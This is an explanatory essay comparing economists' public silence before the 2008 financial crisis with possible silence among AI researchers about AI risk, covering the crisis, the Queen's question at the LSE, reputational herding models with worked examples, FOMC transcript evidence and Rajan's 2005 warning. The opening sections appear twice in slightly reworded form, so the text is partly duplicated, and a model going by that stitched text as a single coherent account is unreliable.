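# Economists' silence before the 2008 financial crisis as an analogue for AI risk

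## The crisis, the Queen's question and the comparison with AI

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 began with losses on American home loans, spread to banks around the world and led to the longest recession in the United States since the Second World War. Few economists had warned of it in public. Perhaps most did not see it coming, but some may have had doubts and kept quiet, because an expert who is wrong alone loses more standing than one who is wrong with everybody else. Economists call this behaviour reputational herding. It interests people who worry about advanced AI because AI researchers might have the same reasons to keep quiet. There is a fair amount of evidence on how well it fits 2008.

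### What happened

Average US house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, and household mortgage debt rose from 61 to 97 percent of GDP, according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, a short history on a website of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Interest rates were low, partly because Asian countries were putting their savings into American securities and partly because the Federal Reserve kept its own rate down after the internet bubble burst. Lenders also began to offer "subprime" mortgages to people whose poor credit history or lack of a down payment would once have ruled them out.

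Lenders could be lax because they did not keep the loans. Securitization means packaging loans such as mortgages into securities and selling those to investors. *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* (Brunnermeier, 2009) describes how a bank pools a large number of mortgages and slices the claims on the pool into "tranches". The borrowers' payments go first to the holders of the senior tranche, who accept a low interest rate in return for that safety. Holders of the junior tranche are paid last and so take the first losses. If a few borrowers default, the senior holders lose nothing. Rating agencies gave the senior tranches their top grade, AAA, using models in which house prices in different regions moved largely independently. The country had not had a nationwide fall in house prices since the Second World War, so the recent data contained no example of one.

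A senior tranche therefore carried a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. It would pay in full in almost any year but fail badly if house prices fell everywhere at once. Andrew Haldane, a Bank of England official, later argued that traditional economic and risk-pricing models do not capture such events. The Bank of England's *Tails of the unexpected* (2012) summarises his argument.

Securitization was supposed to spread these risks among many investors, but much of the risk stayed in the banking system because banks were among the most eager buyers. They also financed their holdings with very short-term loans. According to Brunnermeier, the share of investment banks' assets financed by overnight borrowing roughly doubled between 2000 and 2007. A firm that borrows overnight has to find willing lenders every day. This dependence contributes to systemic risk, which is the risk that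 the whole financial system fails rather than a single firm or loan. Systemic risk is easy to overlook because each bank can look sound as long as one assumes the others will keep lending to it.

In 2007 that assumption failed. Subprime defaults began to rise early in the year, and on 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three of its funds, saying it could no longer value their assets. Banks became reluctant to lend to each other because none could tell how much bad mortgage debt the others had. One measure of this reluctance is the LIBOR-OIS spread, roughly the extra interest that banks charge each other for a three-month loan over the expected cost of borrowing overnight for the same period. Sengupta and Tam (2008), in *The LIBOR-OIS Spread as a Summary Indicator*, put it at around 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) before August 2007 and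 at 85 by mid-September, when the Bank of England rescued the mortgage lender Northern Rock.

In the spring of 2008 JPMorgan Chase bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns with the Federal Reserve's help. The worst of the crisis began in September, when another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, found no rescuer and filed for bankruptcy. The next day the Federal Reserve stepped in to support the insurer AIG. By 10 October the spread was 365 basis points, and governments were arranging an international bailout.

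In *The Great Recession*, Rich quantifies the damage in the United States. Output fell by 4.3 percent from peak to trough, and unemployment reached 10 percent. House prices fell by about 30 percent, the main stock index fell by 57 percent, and the net worth of households and non-profit organisations fell from about $69 trillion to $55 trillion. About four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure by the time the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, wrote its conclusions.

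Brunnermeier compared the several hundred billion dollars of bad mortgage loans that banks wrote down with the $8 trillion that American shareholders lost between October 2007 and October 2008. Most of the harm came from the way the financial system amplified the original loss. Someone could therefore have predicted the fall in house prices without foreseeing that it would stop banks from lending to one another. Claims that somebody "saw the crisis coming" need checking to see whether that person predicted the amplification or only the fall in house prices.

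### The Queen's question

On 5 November 2008, about seven weeks after Lehman failed, Queen Elizabeth II opened a new building at the London School of Economics (LSE). Luis Garicano, a professor there, showed her a display about the credit crunch, and she asked him why nobody had seen it coming. Her exact words are uncertain because, as Rajaraman points out, the moment was not televised. Hello!'s *Queen asks the crunch question* (2008), a report from that day, gives them as "Why did nobody notice?", while LSE's *Her Majesty Elizabeth II* gives them as "how come nobody could foresee it?"

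Garicano replied that at every stage "someone was relying on somebody else" and that they all believed they were acting rightly. The Queen called the situation "awful". Times Higher Education reported on a column in which Tom Utley of the *Daily Mail* called her question the "$3 trillion question" and found Garicano's answer thoroughly inadequate. All Our Yesterdays' *November 5, 2008* (2025), an anniversary blog post, quotes a harsher verdict that Anatole Kaletsky of *The Times* gave three months after the visit: "Economists are the guilty men".

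Of the two wordings of the question, "Why did nobody notice?" is harder for economists to answer. They have a stock reply to "how come nobody could foresee it?", which is that they can almost never predict when a recession will start and do not claim to. Frankel reports Paul Krugman's response to this defence, which was that most macroeconomists had failed more seriously by not regarding a severe recession as even a potential danger, and by being unable to imagine a breakdown of the big financial markets in New York and London. I think "Why did nobody notice?" stung because economists could be excused for not predicting when the crisis would start, but not for treating the economy as safe.

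## The crisis, the Queen's question and the comparison with AI

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 began with losses on American home loans, spread to banks around the world and led to the longest recession in the United States since the Second World War. Few economists had warned of it in public. Perhaps most economists did not see it coming, but some may have had doubts and kept quiet, because an expert who is wrong alone loses more standing than one who is wrong with everybody else. Economists call this reputational herding. It interests people who worry about advanced AI, because AI researchers might have the same reasons to keep quiet. There is a fair amount of evidence on how well it fits 2008.

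### What happened

Average US house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, and household mortgage debt rose from 61 to 97 percent of GDP, according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, a short history on a website of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Interest rates were low, partly because Asian countries were putting their savings into American securities and partly because the Federal Reserve kept its own rate down after the internet bubble burst. Lenders also began to offer "subprime" mortgages to people whose poor credit history or lack of a down payment would once have ruled them out.

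Lenders could be lax because they did not keep the loans. Securitization means packaging loans such as mortgages into securities and selling those to investors. *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* (Brunnermeier, 2009) describes the process. A bank pools a large number of mortgages and divides the claims on the pool into "tranches". The borrowers' payments go first to holders of the senior tranche, who accept a low interest rate in return for that safety. Holders of the junior tranche are paid last and so take the first losses. If a few borrowers default, the senior holders lose nothing. Rating agencies gave the senior tranches their top grade, AAA, using models in which house prices in different regions moved largely independently. US house prices had not fallen nationwide since the Second World War, so the recent data contained no example of such a fall.

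A senior tranche therefore carried a tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss. It would pay in full in almost any year but fail badly if house prices fell everywhere at once. Andrew Haldane, a Bank of England official, later argued that traditional economic and risk-pricing models do not capture such events. The Bank of England's *Tails of the unexpected* (2012) summarises his argument.

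Securitization was supposed to spread these risks among many investors, but much of the risk stayed in the banking system because banks were among the most eager buyers. They also funded their holdings with very short-term loans. According to Brunnermeier, the share of investment banks' assets financed by overnight borrowing roughly doubled between 2000 and 2007. A firm that borrows overnight has to find willing lenders every day. This dependence adds to systemic risk, which is the risk that the whole financial system fails rather than a single firm or loan. Systemic risk is easy to overlook because each bank can look sound as long as one assumes that the others will keep lending to it.

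That assumption failed in 2007. Subprime defaults began to rise early in the year, and on 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three of its funds, saying it could not value the structured products they held. Banks became reluctant to lend to each other. One measure of this reluctance is the LIBOR-OIS spread, roughly the extra interest banks charge each other for a three-month loan over the expected cost of borrowing night by night. Sengupta and Tam (2008), in *The LIBOR-OIS Spread as a Summary Indicator*, put it at around 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) before August and at 85 by mid-September, when the Bank of England announced emergency funding for the mortgage lender Northern Rock.

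The worst came a year later. In the spring of 2008, JPMorgan Chase had bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns with the Federal Reserve's help. In September another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, filed for bankruptcy, and this time the government let it fail. The next day the Federal Reserve supported the insurer AIG. By 10 October the spread was 365 basis points.

Rich's *The Great Recession* reports that US output fell by 4.3 percent from peak to trough and unemployment reached 10 percent. It also reports that house prices dropped by about 30 percent and the S&P 500 by 57 percent, and that the net worth of households and non-profit organisations fell from about $69 trillion to $55 trillion. About four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure by the time the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, wrote its conclusions.

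Brunnermeier compared the several hundred billion dollars of bad loans that banks wrote down with the $8 trillion of American stock market wealth lost between October 2007 and October 2008. Much of the harm came from the financial system amplifying the original loss. A person could therefore have correctly predicted the fall in house prices without foreseeing that it would stop banks from lending to one another. Any claim that somebody "saw the crisis coming" needs to be checked to see whether they predicted both or only the fall in house prices.

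### The Queen's question

On 5 November 2008, about seven weeks after Lehman failed, Queen Elizabeth II opened a new building at the London School of Economics (LSE). Luis Garicano, a professor there, showed her a display about the credit crunch, and she asked him why nobody had seen it coming. Her exact words are uncertain because, as Rajaraman notes, no television camera recorded the exchange. Hello!'s *Queen asks the crunch question* (2008), a report from that day, quotes her as asking "Why did nobody notice?" LSE's *Her Majesty Elizabeth II* gives the question as "how come nobody could foresee it?"

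Garicano replied that throughout the process "someone was relying on somebody else", and that nobody involved believed they were acting wrongly. The Queen called the situation "awful". Times Higher Education reported that Tom Utley of the *Daily Mail* had called her question the "$3 trillion question" and found the professor's reply thoroughly inadequate. All Our Yesterdays' *November 5, 2008* (2025), an anniversary blog post, quotes a harsher verdict from Anatole Kaletsky in *The Times* three months after the visit: "Economists are the guilty men".

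Economists can answer "how come nobody could foresee it?" more easily than "Why did nobody notice?" Their stock reply to the first is that they can almost never predict when a recession will start and do not claim to. Frankel relays Paul Krugman's response, which is that economists failed more seriously in another way. Most macroeconomists, in Krugman's view, did not regard a severe recession as even a potential danger and could not imagine a breakdown of the big financial markets in New York and London. The second question is harder because it puts economists in the position of a seismologist who told a city that it stood on solid rock, which is less excusable than being unable to name the day of an earthquake.

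### Which economists

The word "economists" covers people with quite different jobs. The guest list for the British Academy's June 2009 forum on the Queen's question included university professors, officials of the Bank of England and the Treasury, and economists from Goldman Sachs and HSBC. Besley and Hennessy (2009) printed the list with the Academy's reply to the Queen in *The Global Financial Crisis*.

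University economists have no duty to forecast. Their standing depends on their published research and what other academics think of it. A professor of labour economics who said nothing about mortgage securities in 2006 was not hiding a view.

Staff at central banks and at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the economies of its member countries, are in a different position because they are paid partly to watch for trouble. The IMF's own evaluators judged its work in 2004–07 by whether it had warned members of emerging risks, and found few clear warnings (IEO, 2011). These officials also have a reason unrelated to their careers to stay calm in public, since a central banker who voices alarm about a bank may start a run on it.

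Commercial forecasters work for banks, fund managers and consultancies. Clients pay them for forecasts, so they do have to commit themselves in public, and many of their employers were making good money from the boom. Silence can therefore mean different things depending on who was silent.

### Three possible answers

The simplest answer to the Queen is that economists did not see the danger. If so, transcripts of their closed meetings should be as calm as their speeches, they should have left their own savings exposed, and the events of 2007 should have surprised them. Some of the evidence fits. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found at least a debate about a housing bubble, but concluded that senior officials did not recognise that its bursting could threaten the entire financial system. *A Black Swan in the Money Market*, a study of interbank lending, describes traders, bankers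 and central bankers as puzzled when that lending seized up in August 2007. Garicano's reply is a version of the same answer. If everyone relied on somebody else to have checked, then nobody saw the danger, but the reason was social rather than a lack of ability. When the Queen visited the Bank of England in 2012, an economist there told her that crises are rare and hard to predict, that stability had bred complacency, and that people had not realised how interconnected the system was, according to Fox News' *Queen Elizabeth II tours Bank of England*.

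Alternatively, economists may have seen the danger and kept quiet. The main sign of that would be a private–public gap, a difference between what experts say in confidence and what they say openly. Evidence would include worried emails from economists who gave reassuring speeches, quiet sales of their houses or bank shares, and colleagues who were penalized for speaking up. Later testimony is weaker evidence, because after a crash it is flattering to have had private doubts. There are hints of such a gap. Brunnermeier writes that by early 2007 many observers were concerned about a credit bubble but were reluctant to bet against it, because riding it seemed more profitable. He quotes Chuck Prince, then head of Citigroup, who compared the boom to a game of musical chairs and added, "We're still dancing." But Prince was a banker pursuing profit, and reputational herding is a claim about experts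 protecting their reputations. IEO provides more relevant evidence when it blames "an institutional culture that discourages contrarian views" at the IMF. But it also blames groupthink, in which a cohesive group fails to question its shared premises and so has no private doubts to hide.

The remaining possibility is that economists gave warnings and were ignored. This should be the easiest explanation to check, because there would be dated warnings and replies dismissing them. The commission wrote that warning signs "were ignored or discounted". The best-known example is the paper Raghuram Rajan presented to a gathering of central bankers in 2005. Susan Strange, who taught at the London School of Economics for almost thirty years, arguably foresaw more aspects of the crisis than anyone else, according to SPERI's *Susan Strange saw the financial crisis coming, Your Majesty*. But somebody is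 nearly always predicting disaster. In an interview in which the economist Andrés Velasco retold the story of the Queen's visit, Mounk repeated the old joke that economists have successfully predicted 17 of the last three recessions. An ignored warning is therefore weak evidence unless we know how many similar warnings turned out to be wrong.

These answers can all be true at once, of different people or of different parts of the danger. An economist at a central bank might have said publicly that houses were overpriced, kept worries about certain lenders within the bank, and never imagined that banks might stop lending to each other. Asking who knew which part, and whom they told, is more useful than looking for a single verdict on the profession.

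### Why people ask about AI

Most people cannot judge the technical arguments about whether advanced AI is dangerous, so they look at whether the experts seem worried. Before the 2008 crisis, the experts mostly seemed calm, though the danger was real. If they were keeping their fears to themselves, AI researchers who seem calm might be doing the same. The best-known statement of this concern predates today's AI systems. In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that people may wait for a signal that makes worry respectable, and that no such signal will come. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he meant roughly a machine with the breadth of human intelligence.

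Yudkowsky's argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke was making them cough. Students alone in the room responded 75 percent of the time, while students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt the accepted view but each wrongly thinks the others hold it. Everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so they all see only calm faces.

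A fire alarm ends the stand-off by creating common knowledge, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Each person hears it, knows that the others hear it, and can walk out without looking foolish. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no equivalent. He argued that experts would be able to explain away every advance short of AGI itself, so anyone who waited until it felt safe to worry would wait too long.

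The experiment shows that the effect exists, but the result may not carry over to a profession. The students had a few minutes to interpret an ambiguous smell, whereas economists and AI researchers have years and can talk to one another in private. One reader of the essay objected that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, which would mean that common knowledge only partly explains their response.

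Much of the essay's other evidence concerns people who did not see what was coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later. Neither man was hiding what he believed. Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel on which most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years, and after a silence he got two tentative answers. He concluded that the confident majority had no real model behind their confidence. It is hard to conclude anything about the two who stayed quiet, since they may have been alarmed, undecided or uninterested.

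Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an expert would speak out with 80 percent probability if a danger were real and with 10 percent probability if it were not. The expert's silence then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.2/0.9, cutting them to less than a quarter of what they were. If fear of embarrassment lowers the 80 percent to 20, silence multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9, which gives little reassurance. The same happens if the expert is willing to talk but unlikely to notice the danger. The reason for the silence still matters because it affects what an outsider can do about it. A promise of anonymity may draw out an expert who is afraid to speak, but one who has not noticed the danger will give the same calm answer in private.

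## How concern for reputation can silence an expert

The theory of reputational herding began with *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), a paper about company managers who want future employers to think them able. Under some conditions, such a manager will copy other managers' investments and ignore good information of his own. Copying is rational for him, but everyone else loses the benefit of what he knew. The argument applies equally well to an economist deciding whether to say in public that a crisis is coming.

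### The assumptions

Some experts are able and others are not, but nobody, including the experts themselves, knows which are which. Each receives a "signal", a private piece of evidence about the true state of the world. The signal is usually right if the expert is able and is noise otherwise, but it feels equally convincing in both cases.

The argument depends mostly on a further assumption, that able experts' signals are correlated. Able experts look at the same facts, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, and when something unforeseeable happens they are wrong together. In *Reputational Herding*, slides for an LSE reading group, Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes that smart agents "observe a piece of the same truth". Less able experts agree with others only by chance.

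The experts speak in turn, and each hears what the earlier ones said. Once the truth is known, observers revise their opinion of each expert. They give credit for being right and also for agreeing with the others, since able people tend to agree.

### A worked example

Suppose half of all experts are able. Able experts share one signal, which is right 80 percent of the time, and the others each toss a coin. The world is heading for either crisis or calm, which are equally likely. Ann speaks first and Ben second.

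Ann has nobody to copy. Her signal is right 65 percent of the time (the average of 80 and 50), and observers will think better of her if she turns out right, so she reports her signal honestly.

If observers take both statements as sincere, they can rate Ben by Bayes' rule. There are four equally likely combinations of ability, and each gives a different chance of the four possible results:

| Who is able | Both right | Ben right alone | Both wrong | Ben wrong alone |
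| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Only Ben | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only Ann | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Chance that Ben is able** | **0.65** | **0.53** | **0.46** | **0.13** |

Each figure in the bottom row is the sum of the two entries in which Ben is able, divided by the column total. When both are right, for example, it is (0.80 + 0.40) / 1.85, or 0.65. When only Ben is wrong, it is 0.10 / 0.75, or 0.13.

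Now suppose Ann has said "calm" and Ben's signal points to a crisis. The two signals are equally reliable and cancel out, so Ben thinks a crisis as likely as not. If he reports his signal, he will be either right alone or wrong alone, and his expected reputation is the average of 0.53 and 0.13, which is 0.33. If he says "calm", he will be either right with Ann or wrong with her. His expected reputation rises to about 0.56, the average of 0.65 and 0.46, so he says "calm".

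Able experts in this example always agree, so two experts who disagree cannot both be able. That leaves three equally likely possibilities, and Ben is able in only one of them, which gives the figure of 0.33. Agreeing with the other expert adds 0.12 to Ben's reputation if he is right and 0.33 if he is wrong, so most of the reward for conforming comes when the consensus is wrong. Economists call this effect sharing the blame.

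If able experts' signals were independent, observers would learn nothing extra from agreement. Ben would then expect 0.45 whichever statement he made, so he would have no reason to hide his signal.

Keynes wrote in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". His claim is slightly too strong for this example, where an expert who is right alone has a reputation of 0.53 and one who is wrong with the others has 0.46. But it becomes true if able experts are right less than 75 percent of the time. At 60 percent, an expert who is wrong with the others has a reputation of 0.57, and one who is right alone has only 0.40. Being right alone is weaker evidence of ability when the subject is harder to predict, and financial crises are very hard to predict.

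### When observers expect conformity

Observers who understand Ben's position know that he would say "calm" whatever his signal was. They therefore learn nothing from it, and their estimate of him stays at 0.5 whether or not a crisis follows. He could get the 0.56 only if observers naively assumed that he was reporting his signal.

Ben still conforms, because that keeps his reputation at 0.5. If he surprised everyone by saying "crisis", observers would presumably conclude that his signal really did point that way, and his expected reputation would be 0.33 as before. The herd can therefore form without anyone being fooled, but it depends on how observers interpret a surprise. Moreno de Barreda points out that the model allows more than one interpretation, because what Ben says doesn't directly affect his payoff. Observers could equally expect Ben to contradict Ann regardless of what he knows.

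When Ben conforms, listeners lose the information he could have given them. After Ann's statement, they can put the chance of calm at 65 percent. If Ben answered honestly, his agreement would raise that to 74 percent and his disagreement would lower it to 50, but if he conforms, it stays at 65. Every later expert faces the same choice, so if they all conform too, ten experts saying "calm" give listeners no more information than Ann did alone.

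Ben's choice also depends on whom he would be contradicting. If observers think Ann is 90 percent likely to be able, disagreeing with her cuts Ben's expected reputation to 0.09. The loss is much smaller when the dissenter has the better reputation. An expert rated at 0.9 who contradicts one rated at 0.5 falls only to 0.82.

Experts who are privately confident in their ability may not follow the herd. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment published under the original paper's title, examined experts who have some private evidence of their own ability. Such experts can show confidence by disagreeing. With the numbers used here, a confident expert can gain from dissenting once he thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that he is able. A drawback is that some experts with little reason for confidence will then contradict their predecessors to look confident.

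### Rare disasters

In the same comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen also corrected Scharfstein and Stein's original claim that herding requires able experts' signals to be correlated. They showed that this is true only in special cases, such as when the two states of the world are equally likely. If one state is more likely beforehand, experts lean towards it even when their signals are independent.

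This matters a great deal for financial crises because they are rare. Suppose the prior chance of a crisis is 10 percent and nobody has spoken before the expert in the example. A signal pointing to a crisis raises the chance to 17 percent. If she sounds the alarm, she will probably be wrong, and her expected reputation is 0.34, compared with 0.56 if she says "calm." Under these assumptions, no expert can credibly report an alarming signal when the prior chance of a crisis is below 35 percent.

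Part of the difficulty is that the expert has only two words to choose from. She believes the chance of a crisis has risen from 10 percent to 17, which would be useful for a bank regulator to know. But if no crisis follows, observers will struggle to tell whether her estimate was well-founded.

Forecasts that can take any value suffer from a similar distortion, which *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) explains. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 3 percent, but a forecaster's private information, taken alone, suggests that it will shrink by 1 percent. If the two sources are equally reliable, her honest forecast is growth of 1 percent. Observers who trust her will infer from that forecast that her private information suggested a 1 percent contraction. But she expects growth of 1 percent, so she would rather they thought her information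 had pointed to that figure, which would make it look more accurate. She can lead them to think so by forecasting growth of 2 percent.

Observers may learn to allow for forecasters' shading towards the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found that once they do, forecasts are no longer biased but become imprecise. A forecaster can credibly tell people that growth will be lower than they think, but not how much lower. On this account, an economist before 2008 might have been able to convey that the risks were on the downside, but not how bad they looked.

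### Other explanations for agreement

Experts may all say the same thing for reasons unrelated to reputation. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) remarked in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that "herd" had again become a pejorative word in finance after several widespread crises. In an information cascade, though, everyone behaves sensibly and honestly.

Suppose a line of experts care only about being right, and each has an independent signal that is right 65 percent of the time. The first two report signals of "calm". The third has a signal of "crisis", but because two signals outweigh one, she concludes that calm is more likely and says so. Everyone after her reasons the same way. When the first two agree, there is a 22 percent chance that both are wrong, and then everyone after them is wrong too. Unlike an expert who herds to protect her reputation, the third expert has no reason to hide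 her signal, so she will tell anyone who asks that her own evidence pointed to a crisis.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment shows that in some simple cases cascades and reputational herding produce identical choices. In those cases, no one can tell from the public record which of the two occurred.

Groupthink distorts what experts believe, so they have no settled private doubts to reveal. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models people as choosing how to interpret and remember bad news. In this economic model, denial spreads when it harms others. If my colleagues' denial is going to ruin the firm, the truth becomes more painful for me to face, and I am more tempted to deny it too.

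Pluralistic ignorance also involves private doubts, but it lasts only while the doubters misjudge one another. In the example, observers know that Ben may be hiding a contrary signal, and he conforms anyway. Telling doubters that others share their doubts should therefore do more against pluralistic ignorance than against reputational herding.

Finally, the experts may have looked honestly at the evidence and made the same mistake. This can happen in the example, because able experts share a signal that is wrong 20 percent of the time. Marinovic and colleagues warn against inferring herding from correlated errors or from forecasts that bunch together. Errors can be correlated because something happened after all the forecasts were published, and forecasts can bunch together because nobody has much private information, so everyone stays close to what the public already expects.

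| Explanation | What the expert privately thinks | What would change the public statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputational herding | Has doubts and suspects that others may too | Secrecy, or a secure position |
| Information cascade | Trusts the consensus over her own evidence | Pooling everyone's evidence |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Has doubts and thinks others have none | Learning that others have doubts |
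| Groupthink | Believes the consensus and avoids testing it | A challenge the group cannot ignore |
| Sincere shared error | Believes the consensus after looking | New evidence |

### What the theory predicts

If reputational herding explains the silence before 2008, there should be a gap between economists' private views and their public statements, though it may be modest. Ben privately thinks the chances of a crisis are even, but he talks as if a crisis were less likely. So private papers need only show unease, not a confident forecast of a crisis, to fit the theory. But a gap would not prove the theory, since self-censorship has other causes, such as an official's fear of starting a bank run or angering a superior.

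Experts should also be more candid when their words are secret or anonymous. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, provided an unplanned test. Its members believed that the Federal Reserve erased the tapes of their meetings. In October 1993 Alan Greenspan, then chairman, revealed that staff had kept transcripts, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) used software to analyse what members said before and after the change. It compared newer members with experienced ones, because newer members have more of a reputation still to build.

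As the theory predicts, after the change newer members interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language in the debate on interest rates, relative to their experienced colleagues. But publication also had a benefit. In the earlier part of the meeting, for which members prepare, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics, and their colleagues became more likely to take up the topics they raised. Hansen and colleagues judge this benefit to be at least as important as the conformity.

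The episode also affects how much one can learn from FOMC transcripts. Everyone who spoke at a meeting in 2006 knew that the public would eventually read their words. In *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (2006), Swank, Swank and Visser argue that when transcripts are published, committee members who want to look competent will have their real arguments in private before the meeting and then present a united front. They find the FOMC's record broadly consistent with this. Calm in a transcript is therefore weaker evidence of what members thought than alarm, which is strong evidence that somebody was worried.

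The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys professional forecasters and withholds their names, partly so that they will feel free to depart from the consensus. But Marinovic and colleagues report that, according to people in the industry, forecasters often send in the numbers they have already prepared for publication. If so, agreement between a forecaster's named and anonymous answers is weak evidence that either is sincere.

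The theory also predicts that people in secure positions will express bolder views, because observers already know a good deal about an established expert and one mistake changes their opinion less. A tenured professor or a retired official should speak more freely than a junior economist at a bank. There is some support for this among stock analysts, since inexperienced ones stay closer to the consensus. However, Marinovic and colleagues cite a study by Owen Lamont which found that older, more established economic forecasters made forecasts that were more extreme and less accurate. Security may therefore free people to make mistaken claims as well as to say what they know.

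If an economist conforms only to protect a reputation, their private conduct should also conflict with their public statements, because they have no reason to risk their own savings on the consensus when nobody is watching. An expert in a cascade, or one who is sincerely mistaken, would invest in line with the consensus. The difference may be small, though, since someone in Ben's position, who thinks a crisis is as likely as not, might sell some bank shares without betting everything on a crash.

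### Where the theory fits badly

Some experts do better by standing out. In a forecasting contest with one prize, a forecaster who agrees with everyone else must share the prize when she is right. Marinovic and colleagues show that she should therefore exaggerate how her view differs from the consensus. This makes her slightly less likely to win, but she shares the prize with fewer people if she does. Newspapers that rank forecasters by accuracy create a similar contest, as do clients who remember only the person who predicted the last crash.

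Marinovic and colleagues tested the two incentives against each other on more than 1,300 forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. By their estimate, an honest forecaster should have given private information a weight of 0.13 and the rest to what everyone already knew, but the actual weight was 0.27. These forecasters were exaggerating their differences, the opposite of herding. Overconfidence could produce the same result, as the researchers acknowledge, and so could honest disagreement about how the economy works.

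This is evidence against assuming that economists always make similar forecasts, but I doubt it settles whether they do so before a crisis. A growth forecast can be checked at the end of the year, and somebody's will be closest. A warning that the banking system is fragile has no set date for checking it, and a person who gives it three years early looks wrong for three years. The same economist might exaggerate next year's growth by half a point to get noticed and still avoid saying that the banks could fail. The incentive to get noticed also makes lone warnings harder to trust, since a forecaster with little reputation to lose may predict disaster for the attention.

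Concern for reputation can even push a group towards drastic action. Swank and colleagues model a committee of three that is initially sceptical of changing interest rates and should change them only if all three members privately favour it. A change therefore shows the public that the members agreed, which makes them look able. If half of such experts are able, the public puts the probability that each member is able at 0.64 after a change and 0.46 if rates are left alone. A committee that cares enough about its image will sometimes make the change with only two members in favour. The model makes the extreme assumption that the public never finds out whether the decision was right.

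The fixed order of speaking is also unrealistic. Economists publish when they like, return to the same subject for years, and can usually decline to comment, whereas Ben has to say either "crisis" or "calm". The early cascade models have the same weakness. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, call the fixed timing in these models "unappealing", though they conclude that herds can survive without it. Swank and colleagues drop the fixed order by assuming that committee members prepare their statements in advance, so that in effect they all speak at once and cannot copy each other.

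The version with a shared public expectation probably fits economists before 2008 better than the Ann and Ben example does. It works without a first speaker, as long as people generally believe a crisis is unlikely and observers will judge a warning by whether a crisis follows.

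## Rajan's 2005 warning and how it was received

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the IMF, warned of a danger that most people thought unlikely, without saying when it might occur. He was speaking in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium for central bankers and economists. His subject was how finance had changed under Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire after eighteen years as chairman of the Federal Reserve. *Finder of Financial Fault Lines* (Wallace 2015), a profile in the IMF's magazine, reports that Rajan expected to find that the growth of financial markets had made banks safer. His staff's figures showed the opposite, so he wrote a more pessimistic paper.

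### How finance could become riskier

Rajan's *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005) begins with how financiers are paid. In the 1950s and 1960s, bank managers drew largely fixed salaries and faced little competition. They gained almost nothing from taking risks, and their depositors might run if the bank looked badly managed. By 2005, households had moved much of their savings into mutual funds, pension funds and similar funds, whose managers earn more when returns are high. Savers move quickly into a fund that beats the market but are slow to leave one that lags. Since managers also earn a percentage of the money they manage, their income rises steeply with gains and falls only mildly with losses.

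Rajan describes a typical hedge fund contract as paying the manager 1 percent of the assets each year plus 20 percent of any gain. In an invented example, a manager with $100 million earns $1.8 million a year if he buys safe bonds paying 4 percent. He could instead sell insurance against some disaster, which brings in 8 percent in nineteen years out of twenty and loses 80 percent in the other. His investors' average return would then fall to 3.6 percent, but his own average pay would rise to $2.5 million. There is a 60 percent chance that ten years will pass without the disaster, during which he will look like a better investor than someone who bought the bonds.

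Investors try to guard against this by comparing managers with others who follow a similar strategy. Rajan argued that the comparison makes things worse in two ways. A manager who wants to beat his rivals looks for risks that investors cannot see, and tail risk is the easiest to hide because it does not show until the loss occurs. Rajan's example was the insurance companies and pension funds that had begun selling guarantees against companies defaulting on their debts. A manager who only wants to keep his job buys what everybody else is buying. He may suspect that the price is too high, but his clients will forgive a loss that his rivals have suffered too. This is the blame-sharing described in the herding model. Jeremy Stein, who co-wrote that model, commented on a draft of Rajan's paper.

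Hidden tail risk and herding are more dangerous together. Herding pushes prices away from what the assets are worth, which makes a sudden fall more likely, and the sellers of disaster insurance have bet against a sudden fall. A few independent-minded managers could in principle bring prices back down by betting on the fall, but if prices keep rising for another two years, their clients will have left before they are proved right.

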